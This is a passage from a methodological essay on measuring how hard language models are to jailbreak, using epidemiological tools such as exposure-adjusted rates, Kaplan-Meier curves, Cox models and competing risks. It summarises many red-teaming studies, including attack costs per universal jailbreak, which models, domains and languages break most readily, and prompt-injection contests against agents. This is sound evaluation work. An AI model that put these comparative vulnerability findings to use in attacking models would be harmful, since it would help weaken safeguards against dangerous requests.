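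An attack can make fewer attempts on the target model by doing more work elsewhere. On Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM achieved 60% of goals with a budget of one attempt per goal, but it made 17.5 calls to its helper model for each goal. PAIR needed a budget of 13 attempts per goal to reach 60%, but it made only 7.1 helper calls. A provider that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests would hamper PAIR far more than ReNeLLM, but an attacker paying for the helper model might prefer PAIR.

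Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that all of this work should be measured on one scale, computation. They borrow the idea of a "work factor" from computer security, where it means the computation an adversary needs to break a system. Their unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. A model with *N* parameters uses about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens (short pieces of text), so a tester can add up the operations used by the tested model, the helper and the judge. They then plot the share of goals achieved against the average computation used per goal.

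The amount of computation used varies widely between attacks. On one model without safety training, all three attacks tested achieved every goal within ten steps. But to achieve half of the goals, GCG used 59 trillion operations per goal, while an attack called JailBroken used 9 trillion. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, GCG used 400 trillion and JailBroken used 23 trillion. Counting steps would treat a step of GCG as equal to a step of JailBroken.

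Rankings of models can also change along this scale. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The original model resisted PAIR better when attackers used little computation, but the safety-trained version resisted it better when they used more.

Computation has a drawback for comparing models, though, because it includes the computation used to run the tested model. A larger model therefore seems harder to attack even if it takes the same number of attempts to break. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to achieve half of the goals on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, and most of GCG's computation goes to running the tested model, so size alone accounts for most of the increase. The largest model was also somewhat harder to break, since GCG's success rate after ten steps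 was 73%, compared with 99% on the smallest.

He and colleagues reply that outsiders can only estimate a closed model's computation, and that adding everything together treats unlike resources as interchangeable. An attacker with many processors may still get only a few attempts before losing an account. Two attacks that use equal computation may also make very different numbers of attempts on the tested model.

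I think attempts are the better main unit for comparing hosted models, and the disagreement over units matters less there than when comparing attacks. When the same attack runs against both models, the attacker's own work per attempt is usually similar, so it roughly cancels out. Computation suits open-weight models better, because attackers run them on their own hardware and nobody limits the number of attempts. In both cases, the tester should also record the other unit. He et al. acknowledge that counting attempts leaves out the length of prompts and responses, the provider's prices and the human work of designing an attack.

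### Dollars

Dollar measures usually invert the rate, reporting dollars per success. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost per successful jailbreak as the average effort spent per goal divided by the attack success rate (ASR), which equals total effort divided by total successes. In the two-model example, this is 2,000 / 40 = 50 attempts per violation for A and 8,000 / 80 = 100 for B. The ratio of these figures is the inverse of the rate ratio. *TRACE* also divides a defended model's cost by its cost without the defence, so a result of 1 means the defence made no difference.

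FAR.AI's leaderboard applies the same calculation to money. In its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) divide their spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most requests in a whole domain. Studies set different thresholds for "universal", and this report requires a method to succeed on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

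They assembled 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and tested each one on each model in three stages:

1. Every combination faced 8 goals in each domain, and advanced in any domain where it achieved at least 4.
2. The survivors faced 24 new goals in that domain and had to achieve at least half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 goals in the domain, and those that achieved at least 54 counted as universal jailbreaks.

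This funnel saves money and loses little accuracy. A combination that works on 75% of goals has about a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

The search found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the method gives only a lower limit on the cost of jailbreaking them. A separate set of combinations designed by an expert produced many more jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini.

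Multiplying the cost per jailbreak by the number of jailbreaks gives a total search cost of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Gemini's cost per jailbreak is 4.8 times Grok's, but Grok had only 3.5 times as many jailbreaks. The rest of the difference comes from the higher cost of testing Gemini. Cost per jailbreak is a reasonable measure of what an attacker would pay, but a developer could double its score by doubling its prices, without improving any safeguard.

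Errors by the automated judge can also make the 75% threshold harder to reach. In a sample that people checked, the judge missed 23.6% of real violations and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If those error rates held throughout, a combination would have to work on about 98% of goals to reach a measured 75%. The search therefore probably missed some universal jailbreaks, which would make the published costs too high. The comparison between Grok and Gemini should be less affected, because the judge missed similar shares of violations by Gemini 3.1 Pro and by Grok 4.3, an earlier version of Grok.

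Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the tools. They say that for anyone else, the figures are meaningful for comparing models but not as absolute prices. Even the comparison depends on leaving out the cost of the tools. If an attacker had to spend $10,000 building them, a first universal jailbreak would cost about $10,058 for Grok and $10,278 for Gemini. Gemini would then cost about 2% more than Grok, instead of almost five times as much. The larger difference applies to an attacker who already has the tools or can spread their cost over many jailbreaks.

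Most attackers need only one working jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the effort needed to find the first. They imagine an attacker who tries each combination on 8 goals, tests the promising ones on about 100 more, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The estimate discounts near-duplicate jailbreaks. Grok still takes less effort to break than Gemini in each of the four domains where the search found jailbreaks for both models.

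The ranking of Grok's domains depends on which cost is used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks cyber as Grok's weakest domain by spending per jailbreak found, at $24. By the estimated cost of the first jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains, at $206, and chemical weapons are the cheapest, at $102. The rankings probably differ because many of the cyber jailbreaks resembled each other or only just passed the threshold. The cost of the first jailbreak is more relevant to claims about how quickly an attacker would first succeed.

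### Hours of skilled work

Hours are the natural unit for human attackers and the closest to epidemiology's person-time. But they are hard to measure, because attackers estimate their own hours and the total doesn't show how much of the work a script did.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) used both hours and queries to compare versions of the classifiers that protect Anthropic's models. Red teamers tried to find one method that would get eight forbidden questions answered. A method counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got more than five of the answers in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Some versions had been red-teamed much more than others, so the paper mainly reported vulnerabilities per query.

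| Version | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The single classifier and the two-stage version look identical when effort is measured in queries, but not when it is measured in hours. The only attack on the single classifier that got all eight answers took 100 hours to find, while vulnerabilities in the two-stage version took 33 hours on average. These figures cover slightly different kinds of success, but Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that red teamers found vulnerabilities in the two-stage version faster. The red teamers may simply have sent more queries per hour. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between the two tests.

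With so few vulnerabilities, neither unit can separate the versions reliably. By the same approximation as for models A and B, the 95% interval for the rate ratio between the two-stage version and the single classifier runs from about 0.2 to 5. The older classifiers' rate is 2.1 times that of the single classifier, with an interval from about 0.5 to 9. The precision of a rate depends mainly on the number of successes, so these intervals are wide even with half a million queries.

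Time can also mean machine time. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the number of distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities found per unit of time, within a fixed query budget. This rate rises with faster hardware, so a tester comparing two models would need to use the same equipment for both and allow for differences in the models' response speed.

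### An equal budget for models A and B

The buyer choosing between models A and B can now ask what share of goals the same attacker would achieve on each model with eight attempts per goal. In the first table, A had 20 violations per 1,000 attempts and B had 10. If every attempt has an independent 2% chance of success on A and 1% on B, the attacker achieves 1 − 0.98⁸ = 14.9% of goals on A and 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% on B.

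With equal budgets, A is almost twice as easy to break as B, although B had looked twice as easy when measured per conversation. The attacker would need 35 attempts per goal to achieve half the goals on A and 69 on B.

As with repeated plain requests, though, the answer depends on how the chances of success vary across goals. With a 1% success rate on the first attempt, 100 attempts achieve 63% of goals if every goal has the same 1% chance, but only 1% if 1% of goals always succeed and the rest never do.

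### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

Epidemiologists make the same distinction between vaccines. A "leaky" vaccine lowers everyone's chance of infection at each exposure, while an "all-or-nothing" vaccine protects some people completely and others not at all. If a disease infects every unvaccinated person at the first exposure, and a vaccine of each type is 90% effective against a single exposure, then 10% of each vaccinated group is infected after one exposure. After 20 exposures, the share infected is still 10% for the all-or-nothing vaccine, but 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% for the leaky one. The two vaccines would look the same in a trial where people are rarely exposed.

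By analogy, a model's safeguards are leaky if every goal has some chance of success on each attempt, and all-or-nothing if a few goals always succeed and the others never do. Suppose A's safeguards are all-or-nothing, with 2% of goals always succeeding, and B's are leaky, with a 1% chance of success on every goal at each attempt. On the first attempt, the attacker succeeds twice as often on A. After two attempts, the share of goals achieved is almost the same on both models, and from the third attempt onward it is higher on B. After eight attempts, the attacker has achieved 2% of goals on A and 7.7% on B, which reverses the equal-budget result even though the first-attempt rates are the same as before.

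The two kinds of protection also need different fixes. A developer whose model has all-or-nothing protection can look for the few goals on which attacks always succeed and strengthen the protection there. If the protection is leaky, limiting the number of attempts an attacker can make may help more.

Real models fall somewhere in between, so the tester has to measure how success accumulates. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to do this without paying for every attempt. Their method, SABER, assumes that each goal has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It estimates the shape of the distribution from how many times each goal succeeded in a small test. If the small test made *n*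 attempts per goal, the predicted result for a larger budget *N* is

ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α,

where α describes how thinly the goals are spread near a zero chance of success. The share of goals that hold out shrinks faster when α is larger. For example, if attackers achieve 60% of goals in 100 attempts, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 75% when α is 0.2 and 84% when α is 0.4.

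Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 goals with three attacks, two models and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Simply putting each goal's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula gave an average error of 12 points. This simpler approach fails because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as one that will never succeed. A goal with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but only about a 14% chance of none in 1,000.

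Like the repeated-attempt formula, SABER doesn't apply to attackers who learn from refusals. Its beta distribution also gives every goal some chance of success, so the predicted success rate for any model approaches 100% as the budget grows. SABER therefore can't show whether a model's remaining resistance is leaky or all-or-nothing. Extending a measured curve tenfold worked well in these tests, but a claim about a million attempts would rest almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape.

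## Calculate rates when attacks stop at the first success

In the Fair-ASR experiment, as in many others, testing on a goal stops at the first success or when the budget runs out. A goal adds one attempt to the log if the first attempt succeeds, and the whole budget if none does. Two models tested under the same rules can therefore face very different numbers of attempts, and so can one model tested under two different budgets.

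Drug trials have the same problem with side effects. *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* (Unkel, Amiri et al., 2018) explains that doctors in cancer trials often stop recording side effects soon after the disease progresses, because the patient then comes off the drug. A more effective drug delays progression, so doctors watch its patients for longer and record more side effects. Comparing the share of patients who had side effects therefore favours the less effective drug. Similarly, a model that attackers abandon quickly may have few broken goals even if its safeguards are weak.

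### The exposure-adjusted rate

The usual remedy in drug safety is the exposure-adjusted incidence rate, which works like the rate per person-year in the diabetes example:

rate = patients with at least one event / total time at risk.

For example, *Cardiovascular safety of sitagliptin in patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a pooled analysis of trials, counted each patient's exposure from the first dose to the first major cardiovascular event, or to 14 days after the last dose if there was no event. The equivalent jailbreak rate is the number of goals broken divided by the number of attempts, counting attempts on each goal only up to the first success. The per-attempt rates for models A and B were of this kind, because each conversation ended at its first violation.

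This rate estimates the hazard, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. The estimate is valid only if the hazard is the same at every attempt. If the hazard changes, the rate is an average over the follow-up, as *Adverse events in single-arm clinical trials with non-fatal time-to-event efficacy endpoint* points out, and the average depends on how long the follow-up lasted.

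Suppose a tester allows attackers 10 attempts at each of 10 goals. The attackers achieve two goals on the first attempt, one on the second and one on the fifth, and fail at the other six.

| Attempt | Goals still unbroken before it | First successes | Hazard | Share of goals broken so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
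| 5 | 7 | 1 | 14.3% | 40% |
| 6 to 10 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 40% |

The log contains 1 + 1 + 2 + 5 + (6 × 10) = 69 attempts and 4 successes, or 58 successes per 1,000 attempts. The first two attempts on each goal produced 3 successes in 18 attempts, or 167 per 1,000. The remaining attempts produced 1 success in 51, or 20 per 1,000.

A tester who stopped after two attempts per goal would have reported 167 successes per 1,000 attempts instead of 58, for the same model and attackers. A tester who continued to 100 attempts per goal with no further success would have reported 4 in 609, or about 7 per 1,000. Longer testing alone makes the model look safer by this measure, even though it can never lower the share of goals broken. If two testers tried identical models, one with two attempts per goal and the other with ten, the first model would seem almost three times as easy to break.

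### Why later attempts succeed less often

With only four successes, the drop in the ten-goal log could be chance, but larger tests also show a drop. In the Fair-ASR experiment, TAP's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 60.5% within 5 attempts and 91.5% within 100. That is an average hazard of about 17% per attempt over the first five attempts and 1.6% over the next 95.

A pilot on newer models has the same pattern. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 automated conversations of up to 10 rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three of the four jailbreaks came in the first round and the fourth in the second. Across all conversations, there were 27 first and second rounds, which produced 4 successes, and 88 later rounds, which produced none. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the opening request may matter more than persistence, but warns that the sample is small.

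The hazard can fall even if the model doesn't become more careful and the attacker doesn't run out of ideas. Suppose a model faces 100 goals, each with a fixed chance of success per attempt: 50% for half of them and 1% for the other half. The hazard on the first attempt is the average of the two, 25.5%. But attacks on the easier goals tend to succeed first, so later attempts are mostly on the harder ones. The hazard drops to 17.4% by the second attempt and 1.1% by the tenth. This model is somewhere between the leaky and the all-or-nothing extremes.

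The same sorting probably explains some failures unrelated to jailbreaks. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave agents 20 chances to take a small reward at once instead of waiting for a larger one. Of 84,540 runs, 6.2% failed at the first step and 17.6% failed overall. After the first step, the average hazard was only about 0.7% per step.

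Hazards can also rise, for instance when an attacker learns from refusals. The exposure-adjusted rate hides a rise just as it hides a fall.

### When a ratio of rates misleads

A changing hazard distorts rate comparisons most when two groups have different lengths of follow-up. *Limitations of the incidence density ratio as approximation of the hazard ratio* (Bender and Beckmann, 2019) gives an example from a trial of the prostate cancer drug enzalutamide. In the trial, 20.0% of patients on the drug had hot flashes, compared with 7.9% on placebo. The median follow-up was 17.1 months on the drug but only 5.4 on placebo, so the manufacturer also reported exposure-adjusted rates. These were 14.7 and 12.4 per 100 patient-years, a rate ratio of 1.19 with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.63. By these rates, the drug seemed to have little or no effect on hot flashes.

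Comparing patients at the same point in their follow-up gave a hazard ratio of 2.29, with an interval from 1.73 to 3.05. Hot flashes mostly began in the early months, and doctors watched the placebo patients only during that period. The average for the drug group also included many later months with few new cases. Adjusting for exposure had removed one bias but introduced another that nearly hid a doubling of the hazard. Bender and Beckmann add that patients may have left the trial for reasons related to their health, so the 2.29 isn't free of bias either.

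To find out when the rate ratio is safe to use, they simulated 7,308 combinations of hazard shape, follow-up, effect size, sample size and baseline risk (the share of the control group that has an event). Their rule of thumb depends on the control group's average follow-up as a share of the other group's:

| Control group's follow-up, relative to the other group's | Highest baseline risk at which the rate ratio is usable |
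|---|---|
| Equal | 25% |
| 90% to 100% | 10% |
| 50% to 90% | 1% |
| Under 50% | Do not use it |

This rule applies to jailbreaks only by analogy, and it is probably lenient when used that way. In the simulations with a falling hazard, the average hazard over time units 6 to 100 would be a little under half the average over the first five. In the TAP figures, the later average was about a tenth of the early one.

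The comparison of models A and B breaks the rule badly. A's attackers made 2 attempts per conversation and B's made 8, so A's follow-up was a quarter as long. Suppose 40 of B's 80 violations came in the first two attempts of a conversation. B's early rate would then match A's, at 40 violations in roughly 2,000 attempts, and its other 40 violations would come from roughly 6,000 later attempts. The two models could be equally hard to break, and A's rate would be double B's only because A's attackers stopped sooner. The equal-budget estimates of 14.9% and 7.7% depend on a constant hazard, so they could be wrong for the same reason.

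### Draw the curve

A log that records the attempt on which each goal broke allows a better comparison. The standard method is the Kaplan-Meier curve, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when they lose track of some patients. At each attempt, the tester divides the number of unbroken goals that survived it by the number that faced it, and multiplies these shares together. In the ten-goal log this gives

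8/10 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.6,

so 60% of the goals hold for all ten attempts. Subtracting from 100% at each step gives a discovery curve, which stands at 20% after one attempt, 30% after two and 40% from the fifth onward.

If every attack ends in success or uses the full budget, this curve is the ASR@B for each value of *B*. The method is useful when some attacks end early for other reasons. Suppose an outage cuts off two of the six holding goals after their second attempt. Only five goals then reach attempt 5, and one of them breaks. The share that holds becomes 0.7 × 4/5 = 0.56, so the curve ends at 44% instead of 40%. The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that the two missing goals would have broken at the same rate as the five that remained, which adds 0.4 of a success. Counting the missing goals as failures of the attack would give 40%, and dropping them from the log would give 4 in 8, or 50%.

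The curve also needs an interval. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 75% around the 40% at the end of the original log. The ten goals in this example illustrate the arithmetic, but they are far too few to rank models.

For a single number that reflects both how many goals break and how soon, the tester can add up the heights of the discovery curve. For the ten-goal log, the area under the curve is

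0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + (6 × 0.4) = 3.5.

On average, then, a goal was broken for 3.5 of the ten attempts, including the attempt that broke it. Attacks on another model might also break four of ten goals, but on attempts 7, 8, 9 and 10. That model would have the same 40% ASR but an area of only 1.0. Neither the area nor the ASR can be interpreted without knowing the attempt budget.

### Discovery curves for five models

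In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) apply these methods to jailbreaks. Their automated attacker, STING, targets AI agents that can use software tools. It uses 176 prompts, made up of four versions each of 44 behaviours from AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful tasks. For each prompt, STING tries up to 10 strategies of up to 10 turns each, and stops at the first strategy that completes every step of the task. "Time" in this study is therefore the number of strategies tried.

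The researchers drew discovery curves for five models attacked in English. They call the area under each curve the restricted mean jailbreak discovery, and calculate it exactly as in the ten-goal example. The final success rates, averaged over the versions of each prompt with and without hints about tools, were:

| Model | Prompts with a jailbreak within 10 strategies |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% |
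| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% |

The models stayed in much the same order however many strategies the attacker had tried, so their ranking depended little on the tester's choice of budget. The order could still change with a different attacker. After the researchers had weakened the other parts of STING, replacing its planning model with a weaker one cut the average harm score against Qwen3-Next from about 70% to 59%.

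Two features of the design make the curves less precise than they look. A strategy that took two turns counts the same as one that took ten, so equal numbers of strategies can involve different numbers of attempts. The formula for the curves' intervals also treats the 176 prompts as independent, although they are four versions each of 44 behaviours. If attacks on all four versions always succeeded or failed together, the intervals should be about twice as wide.

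### Hazard ratios and the Cox model

Curves show when goals break, but a tester may also want one number for how much harder a model is to break. The Cox model, the standard tool for this in medicine, supplies a hazard ratio. It assumes that

*h*(*s*) = *h*₀(*s*) × e^(β*x*),

where *h*₀(*s*) is the hazard at attempt *s* for a reference model, and *x* is 0 for the reference model and 1 for the other. The hazard ratio is e^β. The baseline *h*₀ can rise or fall in any way, as long as the two hazards keep the same ratio throughout.

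The Cox model estimates the hazard ratio, *r*, from the order of the successes and which model each came from. If 60 goals are still unbroken on the reference model and 30 on the other, the chance that the next success comes from the other model is 30*r* / (60 + 30*r*). The estimate is the value of *r* that makes the whole observed sequence most likely. Because the method compares only goals that have survived the same number of attempts, *h*₀ cancels out, and long stretches of late testing on one model don't lower its rate.

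Talokar and colleagues use the Cox model to compare languages rather than models. With English as the reference, these are their 95% intervals for the hazard ratio:

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
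| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Values above 1 mean that jailbreaks succeeded more readily than in English. Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, whereas chance alone would produce about one such interval. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, but marginal ones such as Hindi on Qwen3-Next or French on Gemini 3 Flash may not be. The study did not find that languages with less training data were generally easier to exploit, although earlier work on chatbots had suggested they were.

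Final success rates can hide differences in how quickly attacks succeed. After ten strategies on Qwen3-Next, STING had succeeded on 80% of prompts in Telugu and 85% in English. But the hazard ratio was somewhere between 0.44 and 0.74, which means that each new strategy was considerably less likely to work in Telugu. Most attacks eventually succeed with this many strategies, so the final percentages had little room to differ. The lower hazard isn't necessarily a sign of better safeguards, because Talokar and colleagues found that the agent often used its tools imperfectly in other languages, and so attempted the harmful task without completing it.

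They also report rates for an attacker who can switch languages. GPT-5.1's rate goes from 44% in English to 77% if a jailbreak in any of the seven languages counts. But this attacker gets up to 70 strategies per prompt instead of 10, and 60 more strategies in English would probably have produced some of the same increase.

### When hazards are not proportional

The Cox model's own assumption can fail, and goals of mixed difficulty are enough to make it fail. Take the model with 50 weak goals and 50 strong ones, and suppose a newer release halves the attacker's chance on every goal, to 25% and 0.5%. The newer model is twice as hard to break on each attempt at each goal, yet the overall hazards look like this:

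| Attempt | Older model's hazard | Newer model's hazard | Newer divided by older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 12.8% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 17.4% | 11.0% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 6.6% | 7.8% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 2.1 |

From the fourth attempt to the fourteenth, the newer model appears easier to break because attacks have already broken most of the older model's weak goals, while more of the newer model's remain. Once attacks have broken nearly all of the newer model's weak goals too, the ratio drops below 1 again and moves back towards 0.5. A single hazard ratio would average over these values, so it would depend on the budget. The discovery curves are clearer here because the share of broken goals is lower for the newer model at every budget.

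Stratifying by goal deals with the problem. The tester gives each goal its own baseline hazard and compares the two models only within the same goal, where the ratio stays at 0.5. Talokar and colleagues stratify their language comparison by harmful intent this way. Both models must be tested on the same goals, and stratifying doesn't help if the ratio really changes over time, for example because gradual persuasion works on one model but not the other.

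*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) analysed 36,951 conversation turns from nine models to study when models give wrong answers under pressure from the user, not jailbreaks. Hazards were not proportional for several of the features used to predict errors, including how abruptly the user's messages changed. Accelerated failure time models, which assume that a feature stretches or shrinks the time to failure, fitted much better, with a prediction error of about 0.18 compared with 0.34 for the Cox models. For jailbreaks, such a model would give results like "attackers need three times as many attempts on this model", which are easier to act on than a hazard ratio.

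The Cox model was also designed for continuous time, whereas attempts come in whole numbers and many goals may have their first success on the same attempt number. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a logistic regression with one row for each step an agent reached and a separate term for each step number. A tester could do the same with attempts, adding terms for the model and the goal.

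### Account bans and attackers who give up

Statisticians call an observation censored when it ends before any event. Censoring at a fixed budget is harmless because the budget doesn't depend on how close the attacker was to success. Other endings can cause problems. In drug trials, a patient who dies can no longer develop a rash, so death is a competing event for rashes. Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021) studied side effects in patients followed for different lengths of time, as part of a project called SAVVY. They also count stopping treatment because of the patient's illness as a competing event when doctors then stop recording side effects.

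An account ban is similar. Suppose that in the ten-goal test the provider had banned the attacker after two attempts on two of the goals, where earlier there was an outage. If the ban is part of the protection, as it was in the buyer's fraud claim, those goals can't break later. The right tool is then the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which multiplies the hazard at each attempt by the share of goals that are neither broken nor banned at that point, and adds up the results:

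(1.0 × 2/10) + (0.8 × 1/8) + (0.5 × 1/5) = 0.4.

This gives 40%, while the Kaplan-Meier curve gives 44% on the same log. The 44% estimates what would have happened without bans, so it suits a claim about the model's own training. The estimate is good only if the banned attacks would otherwise have been as likely to succeed as the rest.

Bans also complicate the rate per attempt. The log now holds 53 attempts, which gives 75 successes per 1,000. Adding the 16 attempts that the bans prevented brings the total back to 69 and lowers the rate to 58. *Competing risk of mortality in association studies of non-fatal events* shows the same effect. Its 688 hip fractures give a rate of 11.5 per 1,000 person-years if people leave the denominator when they die, and 6.4 if they stay in it.

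A model that is less likely to be jailbroken on each attempt can even be jailbroken more often overall. An example from Unkel and colleagues carries over directly. On one model, every attempt has a 2% chance of a jailbreak and a 2% chance of a ban. On another, the chances are 1% and 0.5%. After 50 attempts, attackers have broken 44% of goals on the first model and 35% on the second. The two percentages are equal at about 86 attempts, and in the long run attackers break 50% of goals on the first model and 67% on the second. The hazard ratio for jailbreaks is 0.5 throughout, in favour of the second model, but that model bans attackers less often, so they get more attempts. Anyone who reports a hazard ratio for a service that bans accounts should therefore also report the hazard of a ban.

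The SAVVY researchers measured how much ignoring competing events matters in real data. They compared methods on 186 types of side effect from 17 trials, using the Aalen-Johansen estimate as the benchmark. Kaplan-Meier estimates were about 1.2 times the benchmark on average and five times the benchmark in the worst case. In a later summary of the project, Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024) warn that these errors don't reliably cancel when two groups are compared. The ratio of two Kaplan-Meier risks was sometimes too low by a factor of four.

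The project also concluded that ignoring competing events was worse than wrongly assuming a constant hazard, which seems to conflict with the enzalutamide case. The difference is probably in how researchers use the rate. An average rate is fairly accurate over the period it came from. In the original ten-goal log, a rate of 58 per 1,000 implies that 1 − 0.942¹⁰, or about 45%, of goals break within ten attempts, which is close to the actual 40%. Extending the rate from the first two attempts, 167 per 1,000, to all ten would predict 84%. The SAVVY result therefore does not justify comparing rates from tests of different lengths.

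Attackers who give up are harder to handle than attackers who are banned. For a claim about how many novices succeed, giving up is a way of failing, so it counts as a competing event. It counts as censoring if the claim is about determined attackers. This censoring is probably informative, meaning that the reason for stopping is related to the chance of success, because people tend to abandon goals that look hopeless. The Kaplan-Meier method would treat those goals as if they were as likely to succeed as the others, which would make the model look weaker than it is.

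Automated attackers can give up too, by refusing to write an attack. Owiredu-Ashley reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests in early trials, and that even the attacker model built for *ADVERSA* refused three times, always when the target was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini received no attack in those rounds, so they don't belong in its denominator. Removing them changes its rate only from 1 in 41 to 1 in 38. A refusal in the first round would matter more, though, because nearly all the successes came early.

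A tester can't calculate what an attacker would have done after quitting, but can log the reason for every stop and calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates. If attackers abandoned two of the ten goals, the success rate at ten attempts is 40% if the remaining attempts would have failed on both and 60% if they would have succeeded on both. When two models' ranges overlap, the tester can't tell from the log which model is harder to break, and it is better to pay attackers to use all their attempts.

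## Adjust for attacker skill and the mix of requests

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when both face the same number of attempts, because one model's attackers may be more skilled. Suppose the logs for models A and B also record whether each attacker was a novice or an expert. For simplicity, assume that the chance of success doesn't change during a conversation.

| | Model A | Model B | B divided by A |
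|---|---|---|---|
| Novice attempts | 1,500 | 2,000 | |
| Violations by novices | 15 | 8 | |
| Violations per 1,000 novice attempts | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Expert attempts | 500 | 6,000 | |
| Violations by experts | 25 | 72 | |
| Violations per 1,000 expert attempts | 50 | 12 | 0.24 |
| Violations per 1,000 attempts overall | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

B's overall jailbreak rate is half of A's, but its rate is less than half of A's against novices and an even smaller fraction against experts. The overall figure understates B's advantage because experts made 75% of the attempts on B and only 25% of those on A. Epidemiologists call this confounding, which happens when a comparison between two groups is distorted because they also differ in something else that affects the result.

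Differences in attacker skill can bias the comparison in either direction. Experts may prefer to attack the better-defended model because breaking it brings more prestige, as in this example. In a contest that pays for every success, they may prefer the weakest model, which would then look even weaker than it is.

Attackers can differ about as much as defences do. Jain, Hartmann and Li (*Adaptive Adversaries*, 2026) organised a competition in which entrants wrote attacking and defending programs around the same underlying model. The attacks targeted AI agents, mostly through prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in material the agent has to read. Success rates varied by 23 percentage points between attackers and by 27 between defenders.

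The mix of requests can confound a comparison in the same way. In a preliminary test, Jain and colleagues ran one attacker against one defender 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three in which it never succeeded. Two testers who drew different scenarios from these 21 could therefore get very different rates for the same model.

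Differences between targets in published tables sometimes also reflect differences in the attacker. *ACEA* (2026), which describes an arena for testing attacking and defending AI systems against each other, warns that the attacker was in a different state when it faced one of the four targets. That target's results differ from the others because of the attacker as well as the target.

Differences in attacker skill are less likely to explain a very large gap between models. In its November 2026 challenge, Gray Swan found break rates from 0.3% per attempt for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold difference. In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how uneven a hidden factor would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. By the same reasoning, the mix of experts and novices could explain the whole gap only if experts'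 share of attempts was at least 38 times as large on Nemotron as on Terra, such as 76% against 2%. That seems unlikely, but a much smaller imbalance could reverse the ranking of two models with similar rates.

### Give every model the same attackers

The strongest remedy is to assign attackers to models at random. Chouldechova and colleagues use a trial with randomly assigned patients as their example of a sound comparison, and the same design works for attackers. Random assignment balances skill, persistence, mood and anything else nobody recorded, on average.

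LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024), a public jailbreaking game, came close to this design. Each round, it randomly chose a model and a forbidden phrase, then gave the player 60 seconds to get the model to produce the phrase. But its results apply only to very quick attacks.

Most contests let attackers choose which model to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The site hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so the default model was effectively random. But participants could switch models at any time, and the better attackers may have switched differently from the rest.

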